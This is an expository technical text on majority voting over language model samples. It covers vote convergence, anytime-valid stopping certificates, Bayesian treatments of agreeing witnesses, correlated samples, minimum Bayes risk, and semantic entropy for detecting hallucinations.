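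This formula measures how good the agreement rate is as a confidence score, not how often the vote picks the wrong answer. The sampling error in the formula falls only in proportion to $1/n$, while the chance that the vote misses the mode falls exponentially. The vote depends only on the order of the top two answers, which can be correct long before the estimated shares are accurate.

Zhou and colleagues regard the slow $1/n$ decline in sampling error as a weakness of self-consistency. They replace the vote count with the sum of the probabilities that the model assigned to the distinct responses in the sample. The sampling error then falls exponentially, as long as the answer isn't very improbable. Combined with a step that discards improbable responses, this method matched ordinary self-consistency on four sets of mathematics problems while using at most half as many samples. However, summing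 the probabilities does not change the model error.

### From one question to a whole dataset

On a single question the vote converges exponentially, but on a benchmark accuracy improves much more slowly. Feng and colleagues explain this by the questions that are nearly tied. Consider only questions on which the correct answer is the mode, and write $d = \sqrt{u} - \sqrt{v}$ for the gap on each. After $n$ samples, the error on a question is roughly $e^{-nd^2}$. If gaps close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, so that $d$ has a roughly constant density $k$ near zero, the average error over the dataset is

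$$\int_0^\infty k\, e^{-n d^2}\, \mathrm{d}d = \frac{k}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}.$$

This is a power law in which quadrupling the number of samples halves the error, whereas on a single question it raises $e^{-nI}$ to the fourth power. However large $n$ is, some questions are still so close to a tie that the vote has not settled. Feng and colleagues prove the result under a condition of this kind and show that several families of artificial datasets meet it, including one in which all possible pairs of probabilities for the top two answers are equally likely.

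The power law applies to the part of the error that sampling can remove. Real benchmarks also include questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, so the total error levels off above zero. Feng and colleagues found a consistent power law at temperatures from 0.4 to 1 with Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, where the model writes a number freely. With Qwen2.5-32B on the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond questions, accuracy often rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. They suggest that free-form mistakes scatter over many values, while multiple-choice mistakes are concentrated on a few options, so one wrong option can more easily get more votes than the correct answer.

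Accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Suppose that on half the questions in a dataset the correct answer has probability $u = 0.6$ and the leading wrong answer has $v = 0.2$, while on the other half $u = 0.40$ and $v = 0.45$. One sample is right 50 percent of the time. A vote over 41 samples is right about 68 percent of the time, because it gets almost all of the first half right and still gets about 36 percent of the second half right. With 1,000 samples the wrong answer wins on most of the second half, so accuracy drops to 52 percent, and it continues to fall towards 50 percent as more samples are added. A developer who tested only up to 40 samples would see a large, real gain from voting but miss the later decline.

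The popular version of the argument leaves out the condition under which voting helps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the key properties of self-consistency that accuracy "improves monotonically with N", the number of samples. It explains elsewhere that the correct answer can win the vote even when the model is right only 30 percent of the time, if the correct answers coincide and the wrong ones are diverse. The list should include this condition, because the claim about N depends on it too.

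Questions differ so much in how many samples they need that giving each one the same number is wasteful. Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, gives more samples to questions whose top answers have close counts, and on average it needs 6.8 times fewer samples than plain self-consistency. Because it works without the correct answers, it also gives extra samples to questions where a wrong answer narrowly leads the correct one. Li and Long derive the ideal allocation, which would give such questions the minimum number of samples, but applying it exactly requires knowing which answer is correct.

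### Certificates for stopping early

The error exponent depends on $u$ and $v$, which nobody knows in advance, so in practice one looks at the counts and stops sampling when the lead seems convincing. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way. A test with a 5 percent error rate has that rate for a single look at the data, and checking after every sample raises the chance of a false positive. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 solve this problem with an idea from gambling.

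A gambler starts with one dollar and bets, before every sample, that the leading answer A will come up rather than the runner-up B. Each A multiplies the gambler's fortune by 1.5, each B multiplies it by 0.5, and any other answer leaves it unchanged. If A is no more probable than B, the fortune can't be expected to grow. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that the probability of the fortune *ever* reaching $1/\varepsilon$ dollars is at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target is 20 dollars. Eight A's in a row are enough, since $1.5^8$ is about 25.6. If B comes up once, it takes ten A's.

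Early stopping is valid because Ville's inequality covers the whole run, so one may check the fortune after every sample and stop as soon as it reaches the target. The stakes may also change during the run, provided the gambler sets each one before seeing the next sample.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate (a martingale is the running fortune in a fair game) uses two such bets. One pits the leading answer against the runner-up. The other pits it against all the remaining answers combined, which avoids a separate test for each of possibly hundreds of answers. Sampling stops when both fortunes reach $1/\varepsilon$. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a limit of 100 samples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this took 75 samples per question on average. It used a quarter fewer samples than the full 100 and had the same accuracy, 62.2 percent.

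Beating all the remaining answers combined is more than a mode has to do. If the leader has probability 0.3, the runner-up 0.1 and sixty other answers 0.01 each, the leader is clearly the mode but loses to the sixty together. *CITE* drops this requirement. It tests whether one particular answer, chosen before the test begins, is more probable than every other, and it divides the permitted error $\varepsilon$ equally among three components:

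- a bet on the chosen answer against its strongest observed competitor;
- a lower limit on the chosen answer's own probability;
- an upper limit on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared.

The limit on unseen answers accounts for the possibility that a strong competitor has not yet been sampled. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this limit is about 0.066 after 100 samples. The method certifies the chosen answer once the bet has succeeded and the lower limit on that answer is above the limit for unseen ones. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, it certified the mode within 512 samples in 93 percent of runs. The Martingale Majority Certificate certified the mode in at most 0.2 percent of runs, even with 2,048 samples.

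Both methods certify which answer the model is most likely to give. They test the hypothesis that some other answer is at least as probable as the favoured one, and that hypothesis doesn't mention the correct answer. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) develops a stricter test, which requires the answer to have more than half of the total probability. It states that a confidently mistaken model quickly gets a certificate for its wrong answer, because the bets gain quickly when agreement is high, whether or not the answer is true.

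Singh and Chowdhury also measured how accurate certified answers are, using Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 with up to 512 samples per question. Of the answers that passed their own test, 94.5 percent were correct, compared with 88.9 percent for the Martingale Majority Certificate and 83.7 percent for CITE. Much of the difference may come from selectivity, as their test stopped early on 65 percent of the questions and CITE on 86 percent. Statistical error does not explain why 5.5 percent of the answers their test certified were wrong. When they checked how often their method certified an answer that lacked a true majority, the rate was at most 0.4 percent.

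A certificate for one prompt is also weak evidence of the model's consistency on other prompts. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems and found that the favoured answer had, on average, less than half of the probability. A test applied to single prompts still issued certificates on 24 percent of them. Those certificates may all be sound for their own prompts, but they don't show that the model usually has a majority answer on such problems. Differences between prompts accounted for about 48 percent of the variance in the votes, so even unlimited samples from one prompt estimate the average only about as precisely as one sample from each of two prompts.

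Li and Long's certificate is of another kind, because it uses questions with known answers. They treat the whole procedure (the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples and the voting rule) as a recipe, run several recipes on labelled questions, and bound the true error rate $L$ of whichever one the developer picks. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that limits how far a predictor's true error can exceed its observed error. For $M$ recipes with equal prior weight and an observed error rate $\hat{L}$ on $n$ questions, it is

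$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat{L} \,\|\, L) \le \frac{\log M + \log\left(2\sqrt{n}\, n(n+1)/\delta\right)}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how far apart two error rates are and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The $\log M$ is the price of trying many recipes and reporting the best. The factor $n(n+1)$ pays for looking at the results after every question, so here too the developer can stop at any point.

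The bound is loose when there are few labelled questions. With three recipes and $\delta = 0.05$, it still allows a true error rate of 52 percent after no errors on 16 questions, and 7 percent after no errors on 256. In a larger test with GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K, a vote over five samples was wrong on 3.9 percent of 659 labelled questions, and the certified upper bound on the true error rate was 10.9 percent. The vote was also wrong on 3.9 percent of the 660 held-out questions. The certificate applies to correctness only because people had supplied the correct answers. It also covers only the average over questions from the same source, so a user can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is wrong.

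## How does Bayesian reasoning turn agreement into evidence?

The voting results describe what a model tends to answer, but a user who has just seen ten samples agree wants to know how probable it is that the answer is correct, given that they agreed. Bayes' theorem is the usual tool for this, and it can be applied in two ways. One treats each sample as a witness with some chance of knowing the truth. The other treats the samples as readings of the model's own opinion and finds the best answer to give if that opinion is sound. The two approaches can produce very different numbers from the same counts.

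### Samples as witnesses

Let $A$ be the statement that a particular answer is correct. Suppose a witness reports $A$ with probability $t$ if it is true and $f$ if it is false. Suppose also that the witnesses are independent given the truth: once we know whether $A$ is true, one witness's report has no bearing on another's. Then $k$ witnesses all report $A$ with probability $t^k$ if it is true and $f^k$ if it is false, and Bayes' theorem gives

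$$\frac{P(A \mid k \text{ reports})}{P(\neg A \mid k \text{ reports})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \left(\frac{t}{f}\right)^k$$

Each agreeing report multiplies the odds of $A$ by the same factor, the likelihood ratio $t/f$. If the ratio is above one, the probability of $A$ approaches one as reports accumulate.

Witnesses who are usually wrong can still be convincing when they agree, provided they rarely give the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely answers, and each witness is right with probability 0.1 and otherwise picks one of the 999 wrong answers at random. The likelihood ratio for each report is then 0.1 divided by 0.9/999, or 111. An answer has a 10 percent chance of being right after one report, 92.5 percent after two matching reports, and 99.9 percent after three. This is the Bayesian form of the hypothesis behind self-consistency, that sound reasoning leads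 to the same answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

### The philosophers' dispute over agreeing witnesses

Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, surveys the modern debate over such cases, which goes back to a passage C. I. Lewis published in 1946. Lewis imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story, and wrote that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". He compared agreement without truth-telling to repeatedly drawing one marble from a very large number and getting the single white one every time. But he required each report to have some credibility of its own, however slight.

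Laurence BonJour objected in 1985 that this requirement was unnecessary. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no single report deserves any belief on its own. He was defending coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by fitting together.

Lewis was right, at least if we express both conditions in the usual probabilistic way. Michael Huemer argued this in 1997, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gave a more general proof. In the formula above, if one report by itself leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged, then $t = f$ and the likelihood ratio is one. Independence lets us multiply the ratios, and the product is still one however many reports agree. Agreement can therefore strengthen the support for $A$ only if the individual reports already provide some.

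A language model's samples can easily agree without providing any evidence that their answer is correct. Suppose a model always answers C when it cannot work out a multiple-choice question. On those questions, twenty identical samples leave the odds that C is correct unchanged. The samples are independent, but they have no individual credibility because the model answers C whether or not C is correct.

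Defenders of coherentism have several replies. Huemer later changed his mind and proposed different definitions of independence and of having no credibility, under which agreement can raise the probability, though he has not shown that it must. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts that witnesses need individual credibility but denies that this refutes coherentism. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, questions whether the Bayesian result carries over to a model of coherence based on explanation rather than probability. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) holds that the result doesn't apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Self-consistency discards such details because it compares only final answers. The details would also be weaker evidence from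 one model than from two unconnected witnesses, since samples that share an odd detail may have gotten it from the same source.

Lewis's conditions are not enough to turn a degree of agreement into a degree of belief. Bovens and Hartmann show in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that more coherent information is not always more credible, other things being equal, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable. Their proof uses pairs of stories in which the more probable story depends on how reliable the sources are, so no measure of coherence can rank the stories correctly at every level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar theorem for just two witnesses who say the same thing.

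A small model shows the flip. Suppose each witness is a truth-teller with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a story at random, choosing a statement of prior probability $p$ with probability $p$. Two witnesses report the same statement. One common measure of coherence divides the probability that both reports are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which here gives $1/p$, so agreement on a statement with $p = 0.1$ is five times as coherent as agreement on one with $p = 0.5$. The table gives the probability that the statement is true.

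| Chance that a witness is a truth-teller | Agreed statement has prior 0.5 | Agreed statement has prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Agreement raises the probability in all four cases, so it is still evidence, but the theorems rule out judging credibility from agreement alone. Agreement among ten samples is more striking when they settle on one of the thousand possible AIME answers than when they settle on one of four options, but how much more we should believe them depends on how reliable the model is on that kind of question.

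### Independent given the prompt, not given the truth

The witness formula requires reports that are independent given the truth, but samples from one model are independent given the model and the prompt. If an observer knows that the correct answer to an AIME problem is 601 and the first sample gives 1, the observer should now expect more 1s, because that sample suggests that this model tends to give that wrong answer on this problem. If the samples were independent given the truth, the first would carry no information about the next.

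*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) makes the same point about several models: their outputs can be independent on each question without being independent over a whole dataset. In its small example, 30 percent of the questions are hard, and each model gets those right only half the time. If every model gets the remaining questions right, each is right 85 percent of the time overall, but only 50 percent of the time on questions that another model got wrong.

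The consequences for unanimous answers can be drastic. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. On 90 percent of questions each sample is right with probability 0.8. The other 10 percent are misleading, and each sample is wrong with probability 0.95. The user can't tell which kind of question is in front of them. If $\theta$ is the probability that a sample is right, which varies from question to question, then

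$$P(\text{right} \mid k \text{ agree}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta^k]}{\mathbb{E}[\theta^k] + \mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^k]}$$

Treating the samples as independent witnesses amounts to replacing $\theta$ by its average, 0.725, before raising it to the power $k$.

| Samples, all agreeing | Share of questions where this happens | Chance that the answer is right | Chance under the witness formula |
|---|---|---|---|
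| 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.22 | over 0.9999 |

Two or three matching samples make an answer more likely to be right, because they rule out occasional errors on ordinary questions. Further matching samples make it less likely to be right, and from thirteen samples on, a unanimous answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Twenty samples all give the right answer on only about 1 percent of ordinary questions, but they all give the same wrong answer on 36 percent of misleading questions, so most unanimous answers come from misleading questions.

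A slightly divided vote is far better evidence here than a unanimous one. If sixteen of the twenty samples agree, their answer is right with probability 0.99, because such a split is common on ordinary questions and very rare on misleading ones. With many samples, the vote is right on 90 percent of all questions, compared with 72.5 percent for a single sample. Voting can therefore improve overall accuracy even when the answers with the most agreement are the least trustworthy.

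The decline depends on the model being more consistent on the questions it gets wrong than on those it gets right. If the two figures are swapped, so that samples are right with probability 0.95 on ordinary questions and wrong with probability 0.8 on misleading ones, ten agreeing samples are right 98 percent of the time. If both figures are 0.8, the probability rises towards 0.9 and levels off. Real models do repeat mistakes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, for example, the few errors that frontier models made were identical in all five samples. But repeated errors alone don't produce the decline, because correct answers must also be less consistent than wrong ones.

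Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed the same effect outside AI in *Too good to be true*. In one of their cases, a Roman pot came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay errs 30 percent of the time. But 1 percent of pots are contaminated because their workshops added the element the test detects, and these test positive 90 percent of the time wherever they were made. After five positive results in a row, the pot is about 95 percent likely to be British. After twenty, the probability falls to about 62 percent, because twenty positives without a negative suggest contamination.

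Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with eyewitnesses. If one line-up in a hundred is biased against the suspect, confidence in guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. If one in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks after five, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They find some statistical justification for an ancient Jewish rule that a defendant was acquitted if all the judges voted to condemn him.

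In the pot and line-up cases, the hidden fault makes the evidence useless, so the probability falls back towards its starting point of 50 percent. On the misleading questions, the samples point away from the truth, so the probability falls towards zero. Gunn and colleagues also describe a milder case, in which a contaminated test still carries a little information, and confidence dips and then slowly recovers as results accumulate.

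A Bayesian method could avoid treating agreement on a wrong answer as evidence for it if the method could identify misleading questions. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) gives each sample a confidence score $C$, computed, for instance, from its token probabilities. To test the hypothesis that a given answer is correct, it multiplies one factor per sample: $C$ if the sample gives that answer and $(1-C)/(K-1)$ if it doesn't, where $K$ is the number of candidate answers. It stops sampling when one answer's product, as a share of the total across all candidates, passes a threshold. If the scores were exact, the samples on a misleading question would have $C = 0.05$, and each would count against its own answer.

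Since real scores are not exact, Aghazadeh and colleagues also ask what happens with arbitrary ones. Let $R$ be the answer in a sample, $a_1$ the correct answer and $a_k$ a wrong one. The outcome depends on the drift

$$\mu_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathbb{1}\{R = a_1\} - \mathbb{1}\{R = a_k\}\right) \log \frac{C(K-1)}{1-C}\right]$$

As samples accumulate, the correct answer's share approaches one if the drift is positive for every wrong answer, and zero if the drift is negative for any of them. When all samples have the same score, and it is above $1/K$, the drift is proportional to the correct answer's probability minus the wrong answer's, so the correct answer wins only if it is the most probable answer. When scores vary, a less frequent correct answer can win if its samples have higher confidence scores. In tests on five benchmarks, the most efficient practical version needed 6.7 samples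 per question instead of 16, and its average accuracy was 0.4 points below that of a plain vote. On GPQA, where the scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, its accuracy was about two points below the plain vote's.

### How many independent samples is a batch worth?

A common way to correct for dependence is to shrink the number of samples. Take $n$ scores, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair have correlation $\rho$. Their average has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)\rho\right)$. An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ uncorrelated scores would have variance $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$, and setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

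$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} \longrightarrow \frac{1}{\rho} \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured $\rho$ for Claude Haiku 4.5, drawing 30 samples on each of 300 GSM8K problems and 150 AIME problems. They used the first ten samples to choose a favoured answer, then scored the other twenty by whether they matched it. The correlation was 0.435 on GSM8K and 0.480 on AIME, so any number of samples counts as at most 2.3 independent samples on GSM8K and 2.1 on AIME. With the GSM8K correlation, ten samples count as 2.0 independent samples and forty count as 2.2.

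This $\rho$ arises across prompts because some problems produce near-unanimity and others do not, so two samples on the same problem resemble each other more than two samples on different problems. For a single fixed prompt, $\rho$ is zero, and forty independent samples have an effective sample size of forty for estimating that prompt's answer distribution. The limit applies to estimates of how consistent the model is on such problems in general. An average over 3,000 samples spread across 100 GSM8K problems has nearly fourteen times the variance of an average over one sample from each of 3,000 problems.

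The correlation $\rho$ also measures agreement with the model's most common answer, not whether that answer is correct. The two benchmarks have similar correlations, at about 0.45, but the most common answer was right on 97 percent of the GSM8K problems and only 38 percent of the AIME problems.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to the correlation between errors in majority votes on competition mathematics. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts would count as 2.6 independent attempts. This figure is reasonable for a whole set of problems, where mistakes cluster on the hard ones, but not for a single problem.

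Using different models reduces the dependence but does not remove it. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) notes that standard methods for combining unreliable sources assume the sources are independent given the truth, and that this assumption fails when models share a base model, a prompt template or a collection of documents. A group of such models can create a false majority. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the overlap among ten openly available models that judged which of two responses was better. Because the models shared errors, even a unanimous verdict provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. In one example, treating 1,000 votes on 100 pairs as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Counting each pair once gave 1.52, which is below the threshold.

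The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, and putting it into the witness formula in place of $k$ does not correct the formula. The substitution makes confidence rise more slowly as more samples agree, but it can never make confidence fall. In the example with misleading questions, the correlation between the correctness of two samples is 0.25, so twenty samples count as 3.4. The witness formula then gives a unanimous answer a 97 percent chance of being right, when the true figure is 22 percent.

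### Summing over reasoning paths

The second Bayesian argument treats the reasoning trace in a model's response as an unknown quantity between the evidence and the conclusion, rather than treating samples as witnesses. Bayesians handle such a quantity by summing over its possible values, which they call marginalisation. Here the sum is the answer distribution $m(a \mid x)$.

Summing the probabilities of all the traces that lead to the same answer can change which answer is most probable. Suppose a model has one trace with probability 0.3 that leads to answer A, and seven traces with probability 0.1 each that lead to B. The single most probable trace leads to A, but B has a total probability of 0.7. A vote over samples approximates this sum and so returns B. This is the best reason to prefer a vote to the single most probable trace.

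Arzhantsev and colleagues treat the vote as the end of a continuous scale. They raise each answer's probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescale the results to sum to 1, just as a temperature of $1/\alpha$ does to the probabilities of single tokens.

As $\alpha$ grows, all the probability moves to the most probable answer, which is what a vote returns given enough samples. For an answer distribution of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the leading answer rises to 0.91 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.99 at $\alpha = 4$. When $\alpha$ is a whole number, we can get the same rescaled distribution by drawing batches of $\alpha$ samples and keeping only the answers from unanimous batches. The rise from 0.7 to 0.99 comes from this selection alone, so it would be the same if the leading answer were wrong.

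The sum is Bayesian in form, but the answer distribution weights each line of reasoning by how often the model writes it, whereas a Bayesian would weight it by the probability that it is sound. A common mistake can therefore have a large weight, and so can several differently worded versions of the same mistake.

### The vote as minimum Bayes risk

Once there is a distribution over answers, decision theory says which one to give. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which researchers in machine translation used long before chain-of-thought prompting, chooses the output with the lowest expected loss. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that self-consistency is a special case. Let the loss be 0 if two answers match exactly and 1 if they don't. The risk of giving answer $a'$ is then

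$$R(a') = \sum_{a \neq a'} m(a \mid x) = 1 - m(a' \mid x)$$

The modal answer has the lowest risk. An answer's risk, estimated from samples, is one minus its share of the votes.

Bertsch and colleagues use this to explain why, in the original work on self-consistency, voting worked better with randomly drawn responses than with the output of beam search, which looks for highly probable responses. Random samples, unlike beam search output, give an unbiased estimate of the answer distribution.

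The rule also changes with the loss. Suppose the answer to a numerical question is 10 with probability 0.4, 20 with probability 0.3 and 21 with probability 0.3. Under exact-match loss, the best answer is 10. If the loss is the distance from the correct number, the best answer is 20, with an expected error of 4.3 compared with 6.3 for 10. A vote is therefore the right choice only when all wrong answers are equally bad.

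The witness argument and the decision-theoretic argument assign different probabilities to the same answer. Suppose seven of ten samples give one answer and three give the other. If the samples are independent witnesses who are each right with probability 0.7, the majority answer is right with probability 0.97, and it is practically certain to be right if 70 of 100 samples agree. If the samples instead show the model's opinion, the estimate is 0.7 in both cases, and the extra 90 samples only make it more precise. The results differ because the witness argument counts every sample as new information about the world. The decision-theoretic argument treats the model's information as fixed before the first sample, so repeated sampling can't justify more confidence in the answer.

 

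That opinion has to be sound for the vote to be the best choice. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that answer $a$ is correct, given all the available evidence. The true expected loss of giving $a$ is $1 - q(a)$, so the best answer $a^*$ is the one with the highest $q$. The vote converges to the answer $\hat{a}$ with the highest $m$. Because $m(\hat{a})$ is at least as large as $m(a^*)$, the extra loss from following the vote satisfies

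$$q(a^*) - q(\hat{a}) \le \left[q(a^*) - m(a^*)\right] + \left[m(\hat{a}) - q(\hat{a})\right]$$

If the model's distribution is the right posterior, so that $m = q$, both brackets are zero and no other rule can do better than the vote. If $m$ differs from $q$, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose $m$ gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the right posterior gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The vote returns the first answer, which is wrong with probability 0.7, while the second answer would be wrong with probability 0.4. The vote can still be optimal if $m$ has the same top answer as $q$, even if its other details are wrong, but decision theory doesn't guarantee that the top answers match.

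Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a bound of the same kind for more general measures of quality. Part of the bound comes from sampling and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. The rest is twice the distance between the model's distribution and the target distribution, and does not depend on $n$. For exact-match loss, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, or 0.4 in the example just given. With 40 samples, the sampling part alone exceeds one, the largest possible loss, so the bound is more useful for showing how the error depends on the number of samples and the model's distribution than for estimating its size.

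The target in this theorem is the distribution of outputs that people would produce. That suits translation, where a good output is one that people would write, but it is a doubtful substitute for the truth on factual questions. If most people share a misconception, a model that matches them perfectly has a distance of zero, and voting among its samples still selects the wrong answer.

A system can choose an answer by ranking the candidates correctly, but it needs accurate probabilities to decide whether to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining to answer. The system should then answer only if its best candidate is more than 80 percent likely to be correct. If the model gives that candidate a probability of 0.9 when the correct probability is 0.6, the system answers with an expected penalty of 0.4, twice the penalty for declining, even though it has picked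 the best candidate.

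## What can entropy and mutual information say about truth?

A system that can decline to answer needs a score that is higher when a wrong answer is more likely. Many researchers use the entropy of the model's sampled answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains why. If a model has learned the capital of France, it will answer Paris every time, but if it hasn't, it may answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin. High entropy would then be a sign that the model hasn't learned the answer, and low entropy a sign that it has.

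If models repeat the correct answers they have learned, scattered answers show that a model hasn't learned the correct one. The claim about low entropy doesn't follow, because a repeated answer shows that a model has learned the correct one only if models usually give scattered answers when they haven't. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the method works because language models have calibrated uncertainty, so the entropy argument still depends on calibration.

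### Semantic entropy step by step

The entropy of exact wordings would overstate the uncertainty, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to solve this problem. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of the wordings is 1.36 bits. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. (Kuhn and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are 0.94 and 0.33.)

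To compute semantic entropy, one draws several samples for the same question. A second model then sorts them into groups by two-way entailment: two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. It is enough to compare a new sample with one member of each existing group, and a sample that matches none of them starts a new group. The probability of a group $c$ is the total probability of the responses $s$ in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

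$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log_2 p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives these five samples when asked for the capital of Australia. The probabilities are invented.

| Sample | Probability of this wording | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 0.30 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra. | 0.10 | Canberra |
| Sydney. | 0.12 | Sydney |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 0.05 | Canberra |
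| It's Sydney. | 0.03 | Sydney |

We can estimate the group probabilities in two ways. Counting samples gives 3/5 and 2/5, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, for an entropy of 0.81 bits. Counting the five wordings as five different answers would have given an entropy of 2.32 bits. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that counting samples works about as well as using the probabilities. Counting also works when a model's token probabilities aren't available.

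The grouping can separate answers that don't really disagree. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some samples said that a television service launched in 1998 and others that it launched on 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and counted the difference as uncertainty.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a model with 30 billion parameters that was well behind the best at the time. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83. Ten samples contained 1.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues later found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for the entropy of the wordings across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. For longer texts, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people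 into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" makes a narrower claim for its method than the method's reputation suggests. The method is meant to detect what the paper calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The paper explicitly excludes errors that a model makes consistently.

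### Better estimates and newer tests

Small samples often underestimate entropy. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, five samples all agree about 9 percent of the time, and the count then gives an entropy of zero. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian estimator instead. They start with a prior over possible answer distributions, update it on the samples, and average the entropy over what remains plausible. For $K$ possible meanings with counts $c_j$, $N$ samples in all, and a prior weight $\alpha$ on each meaning, the basic version is

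$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_j \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\, \psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which most numerical software includes. With two meanings, $\alpha = 1$ and five identical answers, the estimate is 0.35 in natural units, or about half a bit. The full version also uses the probabilities of the wordings and draws more samples on harder questions. It detected errors as well as Farquhar and colleagues' method with 59 percent as many samples. Kossen and colleagues cut the cost further by training a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activations during a single response, whether semantic entropy is high.

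Semantic entropy did less well in a more recent comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods for detecting wrong or unsupported responses on 17 datasets. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering, depending on the model, and 0.51 to 0.62 on grade-school mathematics. Perplexity, a score based on the token probabilities of a single response, did better on question answering with all four models, at 0.67 to 0.76. The earlier studies used different models, questions and numbers of samples, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these, but the method's early success clearly doesn't extend to every task.

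Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that semantic entropy and its main rivals are all forms of clustering. These methods measure how tightly a model's outputs group together, not whether the group is right. For each of three methods, the researchers listed the 10 percent of questions with the highest uncertainty. Semantic entropy's list shared about 24 percent of its questions with the list from a method based on a graph of similarities between samples, and only about 15 percent with the list from a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. If all three measured the model's ignorance well, the lists should overlap much more.

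### Uncertainty about the output and uncertainty about the truth

Let $Y$ be the model's answer to a question and $T$ the correct answer. Semantic entropy estimates $H(Y \mid x)$, the uncertainty about what the model will answer to prompt $x$. A user is more interested in $H(T \mid Y)$, the uncertainty about the correct answer that remains after seeing the model's answer. It is an average over a collection of questions:

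$$H(T \mid Y) = -\sum_y P(y) \sum_t P(t \mid y) \log_2 P(t \mid y)$$

On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always answers A has zero output entropy on every question and 25 percent accuracy. Its answer $Y$ provides no evidence about the correct answer $T$, so $H(T \mid Y)$ is 2 bits, the maximum for four options.

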